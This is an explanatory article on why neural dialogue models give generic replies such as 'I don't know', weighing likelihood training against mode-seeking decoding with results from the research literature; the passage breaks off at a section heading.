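# Generic replies in neural dialogue models and the turn to reward-based training

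## What is the generic-response problem?

The generic-response problem is the tendency of neural dialogue models to give the same few empty replies, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", to very different messages. These replies, which researchers also call dull, safe or universal, fit almost any message and say little about the one they answer. Researchers began to describe the problem in 2015, when several groups trained neural networks on large collections of human conversation. The models were meant for open-domain conversation, which can be about any subject and has no task to complete, such as booking a flight. The problem soon became a main argument for training dialogue models on a reward, a number that scores a finished reply or conversation. Earlier models had learned only to predict what a person would say next.

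### From translation to conversation

Early chatbots used hand-written rules or stored replies instead of composing sentences word by word. ELIZA, a 1966 program, searched a typed message for keywords and rearranged the sentence by rule. Later retrieval systems copied a whole reply from a collection of conversations. The Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which recounts this history, mentions that when ELIZA found no keyword, it fell back on a generic reply or an earlier sentence of the dialogue. Generic replies are therefore older than neural dialogue models, although ELIZA's programmer included them deliberately.

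The idea of generating new replies from data came out of machine translation. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) treated a reply as a "translation" of the message before it. They took a translation system that learns from counts which phrases in one language go with which phrases in another, and trained it on 1.3 million Twitter conversations instead of bilingual text. Without changes, the system repeated its input. Given a post about a soup that smelled gorgeous, it returned nearly the same sentence. After the researchers filtered out such near-copies, in 15% of cases human judges preferred the system's output to the reply a person had written. The researchers also found the task harder than translation, partly because a message allows a far wider range of replies than a sentence allows translations. One of their comparison systems drew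 at random from replies that occurred at least twice in the data, which they assumed would be very general.

Neural networks then replaced the phrase counts. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described the sequence-to-sequence model, in which one network compresses a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network writes the output sentence from that list. They built it to translate English into French. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a model of this kind on conversations, replacing the English sentence with a message and the French one with its reply. The design needed almost no changes and no hand-written rules.

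### How a model scores and picks a reply

A sequence-to-sequence model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and it does so one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If *X* is the message and *Y* is a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then

$$p(Y|X) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

At each step, the network uses the message and the reply so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The vocabulary includes an end marker, so the model also assigns a probability to ending the reply.

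Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to make the human replies in the training data as probable as possible given their messages. It maximises the sum of log *p*(*Y*|*X*) over all pairs of message *X* and reply *Y*. The network predicts each token of the human reply from the message and the preceding tokens, and training on millions of pairs shifts the weights to make the tokens people used more probable. For each message, the objective credits only the reply in the data, even if another would have served just as well, and it counts every token equally, whether it is a full stop or the name of a city.

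Training produces a probability distribution, and a separate procedure, called decoding, turns it into one reply. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps the *B* most probable partial replies at each step and extends them all. Suppose that "My" has probability 0.5 as the first token and "I" has 0.4, but that the most probable completion after "My" has probability 0.1 and the most probable completion after "I" has 0.5. Greedy search chooses "My" and ends with a reply of probability 0.05. Beam search with *B* = 2 keeps both openings and finds the reply of probability 0.20. The complete replies that a beam search collects, ranked by score, form its N-best list.

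Both procedures search for the mode, the most probable reply under the model's distribution, and a wider beam usually gets closer to it. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a reply with a probability of one in a hundred turns up about once in a hundred tries.

### The first reports

The neural models of 2015 did well by the usual measures. One such measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to human-written text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Vinyals and Le's model reached 17 on OpenSubtitles, a large, noisy collection of film subtitles, while a model based on counts of five-word sequences reached 28. They also put 200 questions to their model and to CleverBot, an older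 chatbot. Human judges preferred the neural model's answer on 97 and CleverBot's on 60, with ties or disagreement on the rest.

BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in an output also occur in one or more human reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is hard to apply to conversation because two people who answer the same message seldom use the same words. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) collected several acceptable replies for each Twitter message in their test set and scored human replies against the others. The human replies scored 6.08, compared with 3.21 for a translation system like that of Ritter and colleagues and 0.33 for replies drawn at random. This order is right, but even the human replies scored very low. For comparison,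 the French translations of Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8.

Neither number directly measures whether a model keeps repeating itself, and most of the early papers mention the dull output only in passing. Sordoni and colleagues, who used their neural network to re-rank candidate replies from older systems, called the results often plausible but "generic or commonplace". Vinyals and Le listed "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers" as a drawback of their model, which several times gives some form of "I don't know" in a sample conversation about morality. They seem to have worried more about its lack of a consistent personality. When they asked about its job in two different wordings, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor.

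In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) found the problem in Chinese dialogue models. They trained their models on about 4.4 million pairs of posts and replies from the microblogging service Weibo. Although they had removed trivial replies such as "wow" before training, the models still tended towards general replies and rarely produced details such as names or dates.

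Shang and colleagues distrusted both BLEU and perplexity for this task, so they asked five people to rate replies to 110 posts as suitable, neutral or unsuitable. A general reply could be rated neutral at best. For example, "Unbelievable!" was labelled neutral as a reply to a post about Italy's defence in a football match. The best model's replies were 39.3% suitable, 37.1% neutral and 23.6% unsuitable, so the paper's headline claim of appropriate replies to over 75% of posts counts neutral replies as appropriate. It is unclear how many of the neutral replies were generic, because the label also covered replies that would fit only in a particular situation.

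Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) give the fullest early account in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, and believed they were the first to discuss the problem in detail. They trained first on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles, then on about 196,000 three-line exchanges from film scripts. When they used beam search to find the most probable third line, most results were generic, typically "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". This happened with the model that had the best perplexity of those they tested, so a model could fit human text well and still give dull replies. Replies sampled from the model did not have this problem. They contained many topic-specific words and often kept to the subject.

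Serban and colleagues suggested several explanations but did not test them. There may have been too little data for the models to learn more than the most frequent lines. Punctuation marks and pronouns make up most tokens and may have drowned out the signal from the words that carry the topic. Or two lines of context may be too few to determine a third. They do not discuss a further complication, which is that a model trained to imitate people is trained on many human replies that are no more informative than its own. In one of their printed examples, the model answered "what's the matter, honey?" with "I don't know", but the line in the film script was "oh". In another, the scripted line was "yeah".

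### What the OpenSubtitles data show

Later work most often cites an example from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015; published at NAACL 2016). Li and colleagues trained a four-layer sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles, gave it ordinary questions, and decoded its replies with a very wide beam of 200. The scores below are average log-probabilities per token, so a score closer to zero means the model assigns the reply a higher probability.

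| Message | Top-ranked reply | Score | More specific reply from the same list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

If these are natural logarithms, a score of −0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% per token, and −1.55 to about 21%. This difference compounds with every token, so over a reply of five tokens, "I don't know." is about 25 times as probable as "My name is Robert." For the question about age, even "I'm fine." (−1.06) ranked above "Twenty-five.", although it does not answer the question.

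The N-best lists do contain specific replies, and the model had learned that a name is a possible answer to a question about a name. But Li and colleagues picked these lower-ranked replies by hand, so the table illustrates the gap without measuring its usual size. Another model trained on subtitles, by Vinyals and Le, replied "i'm julia" when asked for its name. It was a different network trained on more data, and Li and colleagues associate it with greedy search, so we cannot tell from this contrast alone which difference mattered.

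Li and colleagues measured repetition over a whole test set with two ratios. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a model's outputs divided by the total number of words it generated, and distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the same total. On film dialogue, their baseline model, trained by maximum likelihood, had a distinct-1 of 0.0056, or fewer than six different words per thousand generated, and a distinct-2 of 0.0136. The ratios measure only variety. On Twitter data, the phrase-based translation system of Ritter and colleagues had a distinct-1 of 0.098, over four times the baseline's 0.023, but a lower BLEU score (3.60 against 4.31).

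Two percentages from the same paper are often used to summarize the problem. Four stock replies made up 32% of the baseline model's output: "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", "Oh my god", and a line rejecting something as a bad idea. In the training data, 0.45% of sentences contained the words "I don't know". The ratio of these figures, about 70, does not measure how much the model overused that phrase, because the 32% includes all four replies, while the 0.45% excludes "Oh my god" and the rejection. The film lines in the test set were also 6 to 18 words long, so they did not include the shortest greetings. The model must still have greatly amplified the stock replies, unless the two uncounted ones were extremely common in films, but the exact amount is unknown.

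Li and colleagues observed that the baseline gave reasonable replies to simple messages but duller ones as messages became more complex. It answered "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks", but when a Twitter user wrote about the song played at their parents' wedding, it replied "I have no idea what you're talking about". This is an impression from reading samples, as the paper has no measure of complexity. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since "What is your name?" is as short as "How are you doing?" and still drew "I don't know". The model probably did well where people have a customary reply that also happens to be the right one.

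### What designers wanted instead

Li and colleagues wanted replies that are grammatical and coherent but also diverse and interesting, and they instructed their human judges to prefer the reply more specific to the message. They remarked that an occasional "I don't know" passes unnoticed in conversation, but a system that always answers this way will seem uncooperative. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) connects this complaint to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of Quantity holds that a speaker should be informative. The paper proposes a direct test using messages from the training data. A model fails if it assigns a higher probability to a generic reply than to the human reply it was trained on for the same message.

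Researchers also wanted models to hold conversations that make progress. Vinyals and Le wrote in their abstract that they were optimising "the wrong objective function". They argued that people talk to exchange information over many turns, and that predicting the next line does not capture this.

The likelihood objective measures only the probability the model assigns to the reply a person gave. It has no term for how much that reply tells the listener, how closely it depends on the message, or whether anyone could carry on from it. A model may still become informative by imitating informative people, as designers in 2015 had some reason to hope. But when the human reply in the data is "yeah", likelihood training raises the probability of that reply.

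Li and colleagues soon changed the rule for choosing a reply, using maximum mutual information to favour replies that the particular message makes more probable. Within a year, researchers had also turned to reinforcement learning, with rewards for the qualities they wanted in a reply. Counting how often the model still produces "I don't know" is an unreliable test of either remedy. The phrase may become rare because the model now connects its reply more closely to the message, or because training has penalized that phrase and another convenient one has replaced it. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem* criticizes earlier work for proposing remedies without the analysis needed to tell whether they relieved this problem or a different one. It is similarly unclear whether rewards correct whatever makes dull replies so probable or only hide the symptom.

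## Is the fault in likelihood training or in picking the most likely reply?

The first papers on generic replies blamed the "objective function". They used the phrase for both the training objective, which makes human replies as probable as possible, and the decoding rule, which chooses the most probable reply once training is over. Li and colleagues first blamed training, writing that optimising for likelihood leads models to give safe replies a high probability. A few pages later they blamed decoding, specifically the search for the most probable reply to a message. Yet their main remedy, maximum mutual information, changed only the decoding.

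Either fault can occur without the other. Training may give "I don't know" more probability than people's use of it warrants. Even if the model's distribution is right, the most likely reply may still be a bad one.

### A perfect model that is always dull

Suppose that people asked "What is your name?" answer "I don't know" 2% of the time and give each of 98 names 1% of the time. A perfect model assigns exactly these probabilities. Sampling from it produces "I don't know" 2% of the time. Always picking its most likely reply produces "I don't know" every time, fifty times as often as people say it, even though the model has no error. The four stock replies that made up 32% of Li and colleagues' output are therefore not in themselves evidence of bad training.

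The training loss cannot reveal this, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on how anyone later picks a reply. If *p* is the distribution of human replies to a message and *q* is the model's, the expected loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_{Y} p(Y)\log q(Y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy of *p*, measures how unpredictable the human replies are, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p* and is zero only when they are equal. The perfect model in the example therefore has the lowest possible loss, 4.591 in natural logarithms, or a perplexity of 98.6 if each reply counts as one unit. It still gives the dull reply one time in fifty if replies are sampled, and every time if the most likely reply is picked.

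Now take a slightly wrong model that gives "I don't know" 0.9% and divides the rest equally among the names, about 1.01% each. Its loss is 4.596 and its perplexity 99.1, so by the usual measure it is marginally worse. But its mode is a name, and a decoder that looks for the mode will never return "I don't know". (It may well return the same name every time, which is hardly a good summary of the distribution either.)

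A large error does raise the loss. A model that gave the dull reply 30% of the time would have a perplexity of 130. But a researcher would have to know that 98.6 was attainable to recognise the error from that number alone, and nobody knows the entropy of human conversation.

*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem* proposes a test that a model fails if it makes a generic reply more probable than the human reply it was trained on. The perfect model in the example fails this test for all 98 names, so the test can detect a dull mode but not whether training put it there by mistake.

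### Evidence against the search

Translation researchers distinguish search errors from model errors. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as the decoder missing the highest-scoring output, and a model error as the model scoring a worse output above a better one. If the dull reply is the one the model scores highest, a decoder that makes more search errors should produce fewer dull replies.

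Li and colleagues' Twitter results fit this prediction. With a beam of 200, their baseline had a distinct-2 of 0.107. Greedy search, which explores far less, reached 0.148, with a slightly higher BLEU score (4.51 against 4.31). Li and colleagues attribute the extra diversity to search errors. The gain is modest, as expected, because greedy search also looks for the most likely reply. Sampling differs more sharply from beam search, as Serban and colleagues had noticed, although they did not count their dull replies.

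In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared decoding methods quantitatively, though on web text rather than dialogue. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They then compared 5,000 continuations from each decoding method with human-written text.

| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Self-BLEU | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
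|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, *B* = 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling, all tokens | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling, 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Self-BLEU measures how much each passage resembles the others produced by the same method, so a lower value means more variety. HUSE combines human judgements with the model's probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell the text from human writing, and higher is better.

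The perplexities show that human text is much less probable under the model than beam search's output. So the problem isn't that the search missed good text with a higher probability, and a better search would move even further from human text. With beams of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening it was given. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the lower probability of human text is a property of language itself. They cite Grice's maxims, under which speakers avoid stating the obvious, and infer that text made of the most predictable word at every point would be unlike anything people write.

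Much of what they measured is looping within one long passage, and a five-word reply has little room to loop. The self-BLEU scores are more relevant to generic replies because they compare outputs with one another. By this measure too, greedy and beam search produced more uniform text than people did, while sampling from all tokens did not. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens scored in between, at 0.39.

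Sampling from all tokens, by contrast, often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues trace this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have 1% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, while a reply of ten tokens has about a 10% chance. The lower risk in short replies may be one reason sampling already looked acceptable in early dialogue models.

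Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws the next token from the set. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 and thousands of others share the remaining 0.05, then *p* = 0.9 keeps the three and discards the rest. The set grows when many tokens are plausible. Top-*k* sampling, the main alternative, keeps a fixed number of tokens at every step.

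Both kinds of truncation remove nonsense, but they also move the output back towards the mode. If each reply in the names example is treated as one token, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 raises the share of "I don't know" only from 2% to 2.1%. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 10 raises it to 18%, because it discards 89 of the names but keeps the dull reply. Holtzman and colleagues warn that a small *k* can give bland text when many next words are plausible.

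### Bad modes in translation

Translation is a useful comparison because the source sentence largely fixes what the output should mean. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation, or mode, of each of 2,169 English sentences under an English–German model. They first ran a beam search to get a complete translation with a known score. They then searched the alternatives depth-first, abandoning any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far. This search is certain to find the mode because each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it gets longer.

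For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was empty. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search, which always finds the most likely translation, scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with a beam size of 10 scored 30.3, although it missed the most likely translation for 57.7% of sentences. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source did not help much, because many of the most likely ones were still less than half as long as the source. But when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0 on the roughly half of the test set where this was feasible.

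They considered the empty translations a serious model error and found it highly unsatisfactory that a translation system would work only with the right number of search errors.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) disagreed in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding is translation researchers' term for searching for the mode, the model's single most likely output. Eikema and Aziz argued that the mode is only one of a vast number of possible outputs and is poor evidence about the distribution as a whole. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions, and drew 1,000 samples for each input. On held-out data, the samples were fairly close to human translations in length, word frequencies and word order. Beam search output differed more from the human translations in nearly every comparison, and was usually shorter.

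The empty translation, which was often the mode in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, was rare in these samples. It appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out inputs, depending on the language pair, and in those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average. The beam search output was often just as rare. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from outside the training domain, it appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than 10% of inputs.

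The two papers agree on the facts but differ over what should count as a failure. An empty translation is wrong, so a model that gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance has made an error, unless the training data contained such cases. But the error is small, and a user who sampled from the model would seldom see it. Always picking the most likely translation makes the empty one the output for half of all sentences. I agree with Eikema and Aziz that most of the problem comes from this way of decoding, although their samples were not good translations either. A single sample scored lower on average than beam search in every language pair, by as much as 14.4 points on METEOR, which, like BLEU, compares output with a human translation.

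### Evidence against the training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective itself. They wrote that changes to decoding do not address the core problem, because "the model's underlying sequence probabilities are clearly not correct". They trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and looked at the token it ranked first at each position in real text. This token had already occurred in the preceding 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the words people wrote. The top-ranked tokens included 11,600 different words, while the human text included 18,900. When the model continued a text by greedy search, 44.2% of the four-word sequences it produced were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

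These gaps are large, but all three measurements use only top-ranked tokens, so they do not distinguish a wrong distribution from a correct one with an unrepresentative mode. Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write "the" 10% of the time and each of 900 nouns 0.1% of the time. A perfect model would rank "the" first every time, so its top-ranked tokens would include only one word where human text has hundreds. Some of the difference Welleck and colleagues measured would therefore remain even if training had succeeded completely.

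They also made an argument that does not depend on these counts. Likelihood training fits the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks highest, although greedy and beam search depend on that. It also trains the model only to predict the next token of human-written text, so it does not correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own output. Their best evidence is a pair of models with nearly equal perplexity, 25.64 and 25.42, the second of which was briefly trained further with a penalty on repetition. Under beam search, repeated four-word sequences fell from 52.3% to 1.9%. As with the names, a tiny change in the loss accompanied a large change in what the search returned. So likelihood training is at fault at least for leaving the most likely output almost unconstrained, which is a weaker charge than having learned false frequencies.

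A cleaner test of the learned frequencies would use unrestricted samples instead of the most likely reply. If a model's distribution matched that of human text, its samples would on average be as probable under the model as human text is. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.73 for GPT-2's samples and 12.38 for human text, so GPT-2 fails this test. The learned distribution was wrong, but in the opposite direction from dullness, because the samples contained too many improbable words.

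Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, identified one probable source of such errors. A language model computes its scores for a large vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible pattern of probabilities, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. They proved that if a model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, it never overestimates any token's probability by more than 1 − *e*^(−δ), or about one percentage point when δ = 0.01. On this account, truncated sampling works because it compensates for a fault in the model, since dropping every token with a probability below this bound removes all the tokens that could never occur there in real text, along with some that could.

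None of these experiments settles whether generic replies in dialogue come from likelihood training or from picking the most likely reply. Settling it would require counting the generic replies among a dialogue model's unrestricted samples and comparing them with the human replies to the same messages.

### How a little dull text becomes the mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) offered a third explanation in *MAP's not dead yet*. A small amount of low-variety text in the training data is enough to make the most likely output a poor one, even if the model is not flawed and there is nothing inherently wrong with most likely outputs.

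Suppose that good outputs are spread evenly over *N* possibilities, and that a share ε of the data comes instead from *M* bad outputs, also spread evenly. Each good output then has probability (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad one ε/*M*. A bad output is the mode whenever

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the bad ones must make up more than a third of the data before one of them becomes the most likely translation. In the paper's example of a scientific abstract that can be written in 2¹⁰⁰ good ways, a bad share above 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one abstract in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most likely abstract would be bad, but sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

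For the 98 names, *N* = 98 and *M* = 1, so the threshold is about 1.01%. In Li and colleagues' subtitles, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". If that phrase alone made up 0.45% of the replies to every message, it would be the most likely reply wherever people had more than about 221 equally likely alternatives. This is only a rough guide, because real replies are not equally likely, but it suggests that a dull reply can be the most likely one even when little of the data is dull.

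This argument also explains why dialogue models returned the same few replies again and again, which Eikema and Aziz's does not. They called the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little probability, but an arbitrary mode would be a different odd reply for each message. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), accepts their conclusion about the mode but explains why the mode is bad. Variety divides the probability of good outputs among many alternatives, while a stock phrase keeps all of its probability.

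Yoshida and colleagues tested the idea by extending Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to larger models. The most likely output was empty for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese–English translation model and for 28.7% of inputs to a GPT-2 model trained to finish short stories. They then gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that other researchers had trained further to follow instructions or chat. The most likely output was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Yet the empty reply typically had a probability of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ under LLaMA-7B, or about one draw in 9,000.

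Two details support their explanation. First, most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended requests. Second, as source sentences grew longer, the empty output was the mode more often, even though the translation model gave it less probability. This happened because the number of good translations grew faster than the probability of the empty one fell.

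When the researchers searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the most probable output of any length was empty, but it was only about five times as probable as the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." For LLaMA-7B, the researchers added a classifier that steered beam search away from poor outputs. Human raters preferred its outputs in 55.0% of comparisons and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%.

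They do not claim that real models are free of error. The story data were clean, so they attribute the empty endings to the model, probably to traces of its earlier training. The argument also needs some adjustment for conversation, because an empty translation is noise that careful cleaning could remove from the data, but "I don't know" is often a sincere and correct answer. The arithmetic is still the same, so the most likely reply could be dull even in a perfectly clean collection of conversations.

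### Is sampling only added noise?

If the problem is picking the most likely reply, sampling seems the obvious fix. Li and colleagues rejected it in a footnote because they thought researchers should find a proper objective and optimise it exactly, "rather than cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it".

A sampler draws each reply with the probability the model assigns it, which is what likelihood training fits the model to do. Calling this "noise" is misleading because the sampler does not start from a correct answer and disturb it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes sampling without truncation as the only decoding rule that exactly reproduces the fitted distribution. Searching for the mode departs from the training objective, because nothing in that objective requires the single most probable reply to be a good one.

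How robust sampling is depends on the kind of errors in the data. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples would average ten mistakes, and only about 0.003% would contain none (0.9¹⁰⁰; the paper prints a far smaller figure). The mode, the single most likely story, would be spelled perfectly. If the same error appeared throughout the data, however, the mode would contain it too.

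Sampling can also meet Li and colleagues' demand for a proper objective. Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which they drew 30 translations for each sentence, scored each against the others with METEOR, and returned the one with the highest average. Across their language pairs, the method scored 30.2 on held-out data, against 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single sample. On the test sets it was level with beam search overall (28.8 against 28.6), but behind it for German and English. In the example of the names, "My name is Robert" and "My name is John" share most of their words and so raise each other's scores, while "I don't know" resembles none of the name replies and scores lower. If only identical replies counted as similar, the method would again return the most likely reply. It might do less well in open conversation, where two good replies may share no words.

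Practice has since moved towards sampling. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as more common than beam search for open-ended text because the results are more varied, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. But the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) finds that greedy search is still widely used, although it tends to produce repetitive output, and *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses beam search to estimate how uncertain a model is. LLaMA-7B appears to be the largest model whose exact modes have been published, so the modes of today's much larger chat models are unknown. However, Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2023 that newer models ran into the problems of greedy decoding less often.

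Part of Li and colleagues' objection still holds. A person who gives their name as "Robert" is called Robert, but a model that samples its replies may answer "Robert" now and "John" a minute later. Sampling can also, at best, reproduce the human rate of dull replies. If people answered a third of all messages with "I don't know", a perfect model sampled without error would do so too.

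## Why does one reply become likely after almost any message?

A stock phrase can be the most likely reply to a message because people's other replies split the remaining probability. That alone does not explain why the same phrase is the most likely reply to both a question about someone's age and a story about a wedding.

Averaging partly explains this. In the earlier example with 98 names, suppose each person gives their own name 98% of the time and answers "I don't know" 2% of the time. Anyone who knew which person was speaking would expect the name over "I don't know" by 49 to 1. A model that cannot tell the speakers apart can do no better than average their replies, which gives the earlier figures of 1% for each name and 2% for "I don't know". Averaging lowers the probability of a reply that occurs in only one situation, but not of one that is equally likely in all of them. Most of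 the causes that researchers have proposed for generic replies are reasons why a dialogue model averages over so many situations.

### Many good replies to one message

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, attributed generic replies to the one-to-many problem, in which one message has many acceptable replies with different meanings. A person asked "What are you going to do?" may be about to have lunch, watch a film or go to sleep, and the question doesn't favour any of these answers. Acceptable translations of a sentence rarely differ so much in meaning. Since the same kind of network translated well but conversed badly, they suspected that this difference in the data was the cause.

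They tested the idea by mismatching sentence pairs in a translation system's training data. They shuffled the German side of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of 5.8 million English–German pairs, so that the affected English sentences were paired with German ones from elsewhere in the collection, and trained a model on each version. For comparison, they trained the same network with the same settings on 221,000 exchanges from film scripts. In the results below, word rarity is the average negative log-frequency of the output's words in the training data, so a higher number means rarer words. Entropy measures how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary.

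| Text | Length, % of human text | Word rarity | Entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, human | 100 | 8.79 | 8.91 | – |
| Dialogue, model | 81.3 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, human | 100 | 11.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Translation, model | 98.9 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
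| 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Shuffling the pairs made the translation system's output shorter and less varied, and its words more common. Wei and colleagues cautiously concluded that the one-to-many problem could be one cause of dull replies. But the output hardly shortened until few correct pairs were left to learn from. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, it was still 92.6% as long as human translations, compared with 81.3% for the dialogue model. Shuffling the last quarter shortened the output about three times as much as shuffling the first three quarters.

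The word measures fit the conjecture somewhat better. At 75% shuffling, the output was 0.8 below human text in rarity and 0.81 below in entropy, fairly close to the dialogue model's gaps of 0.71 and 0.99. But shuffling accounts for only part of the difference, because the system was already 0.3 and 0.22 below human text without it.

Unrelated sentences are a poor stand-in for several good replies, because each one has very little probability. If an English sentence has 20 good translations and the shuffled sentences are 5.8 million different ones, the threshold that Yoshida and colleagues derived for bad modes implies that the wrong sentences must make up more than 99.999% of the data before one of them becomes the most likely output. Conversation has a great many good replies and only a handful of stock ones, so a stock reply can become the most likely output much more easily. This difference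 may be why partial shuffling did so little in the experiment.

After complete shuffling, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, so the best a model can do is ignore its input and learn which German sentences are common. The entropy of 4.46 suggests that the model did roughly this. If the figures are in bits, as their size implies, the output had the variety of about 22 equally common words, down from about 1,000. Real conversation differs from this test because a message does narrow down the reply, even if it doesn't fully determine it.

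Comparing the networks' internal states gave mixed results. Earlier research had found that translation networks keep track of how many words they have written, and that a simple linear formula can recover this count from the network's internal state. Wei and colleagues measured how well the formula worked on a scale from 0 to 1. For the part of the network that writes the output, it scored 0.87 in the translation system trained without shuffling, between 0.62 and 0.72 under partial shuffling, and 0.17 in the dialogue model. With all pairs shuffled, the score rose back to 0.85, and they had no good explanation for this. The fully shuffled system was the only shuffled one whose output was shorter than the dialogue model's, yet its score was the furthest of the shuffled systems from the dialogue model's.

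The training data also contain fewer messages with several replies than the term "one-to-many" suggests. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) reports that 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written for learners of English, occur with only one reply. A network that memorised such data would have more than one reply to choose from for only one message in six. The many replies to "What did you do today?" mostly belong to slightly different messages in different conversations, and they compete only because the network treats those messages as alike, which it must do to answer a message it has never seen.

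Csaky and colleagues also describe the reverse, a many-to-one problem, in which a reply such as "I don't know" follows a wide range of messages. The one-to-many problem divides probability among the specific replies to a message, and the many-to-one problem makes the same generic phrase a possible reply each time, so that phrase can be more likely than any specific reply.

### An argument from the loss

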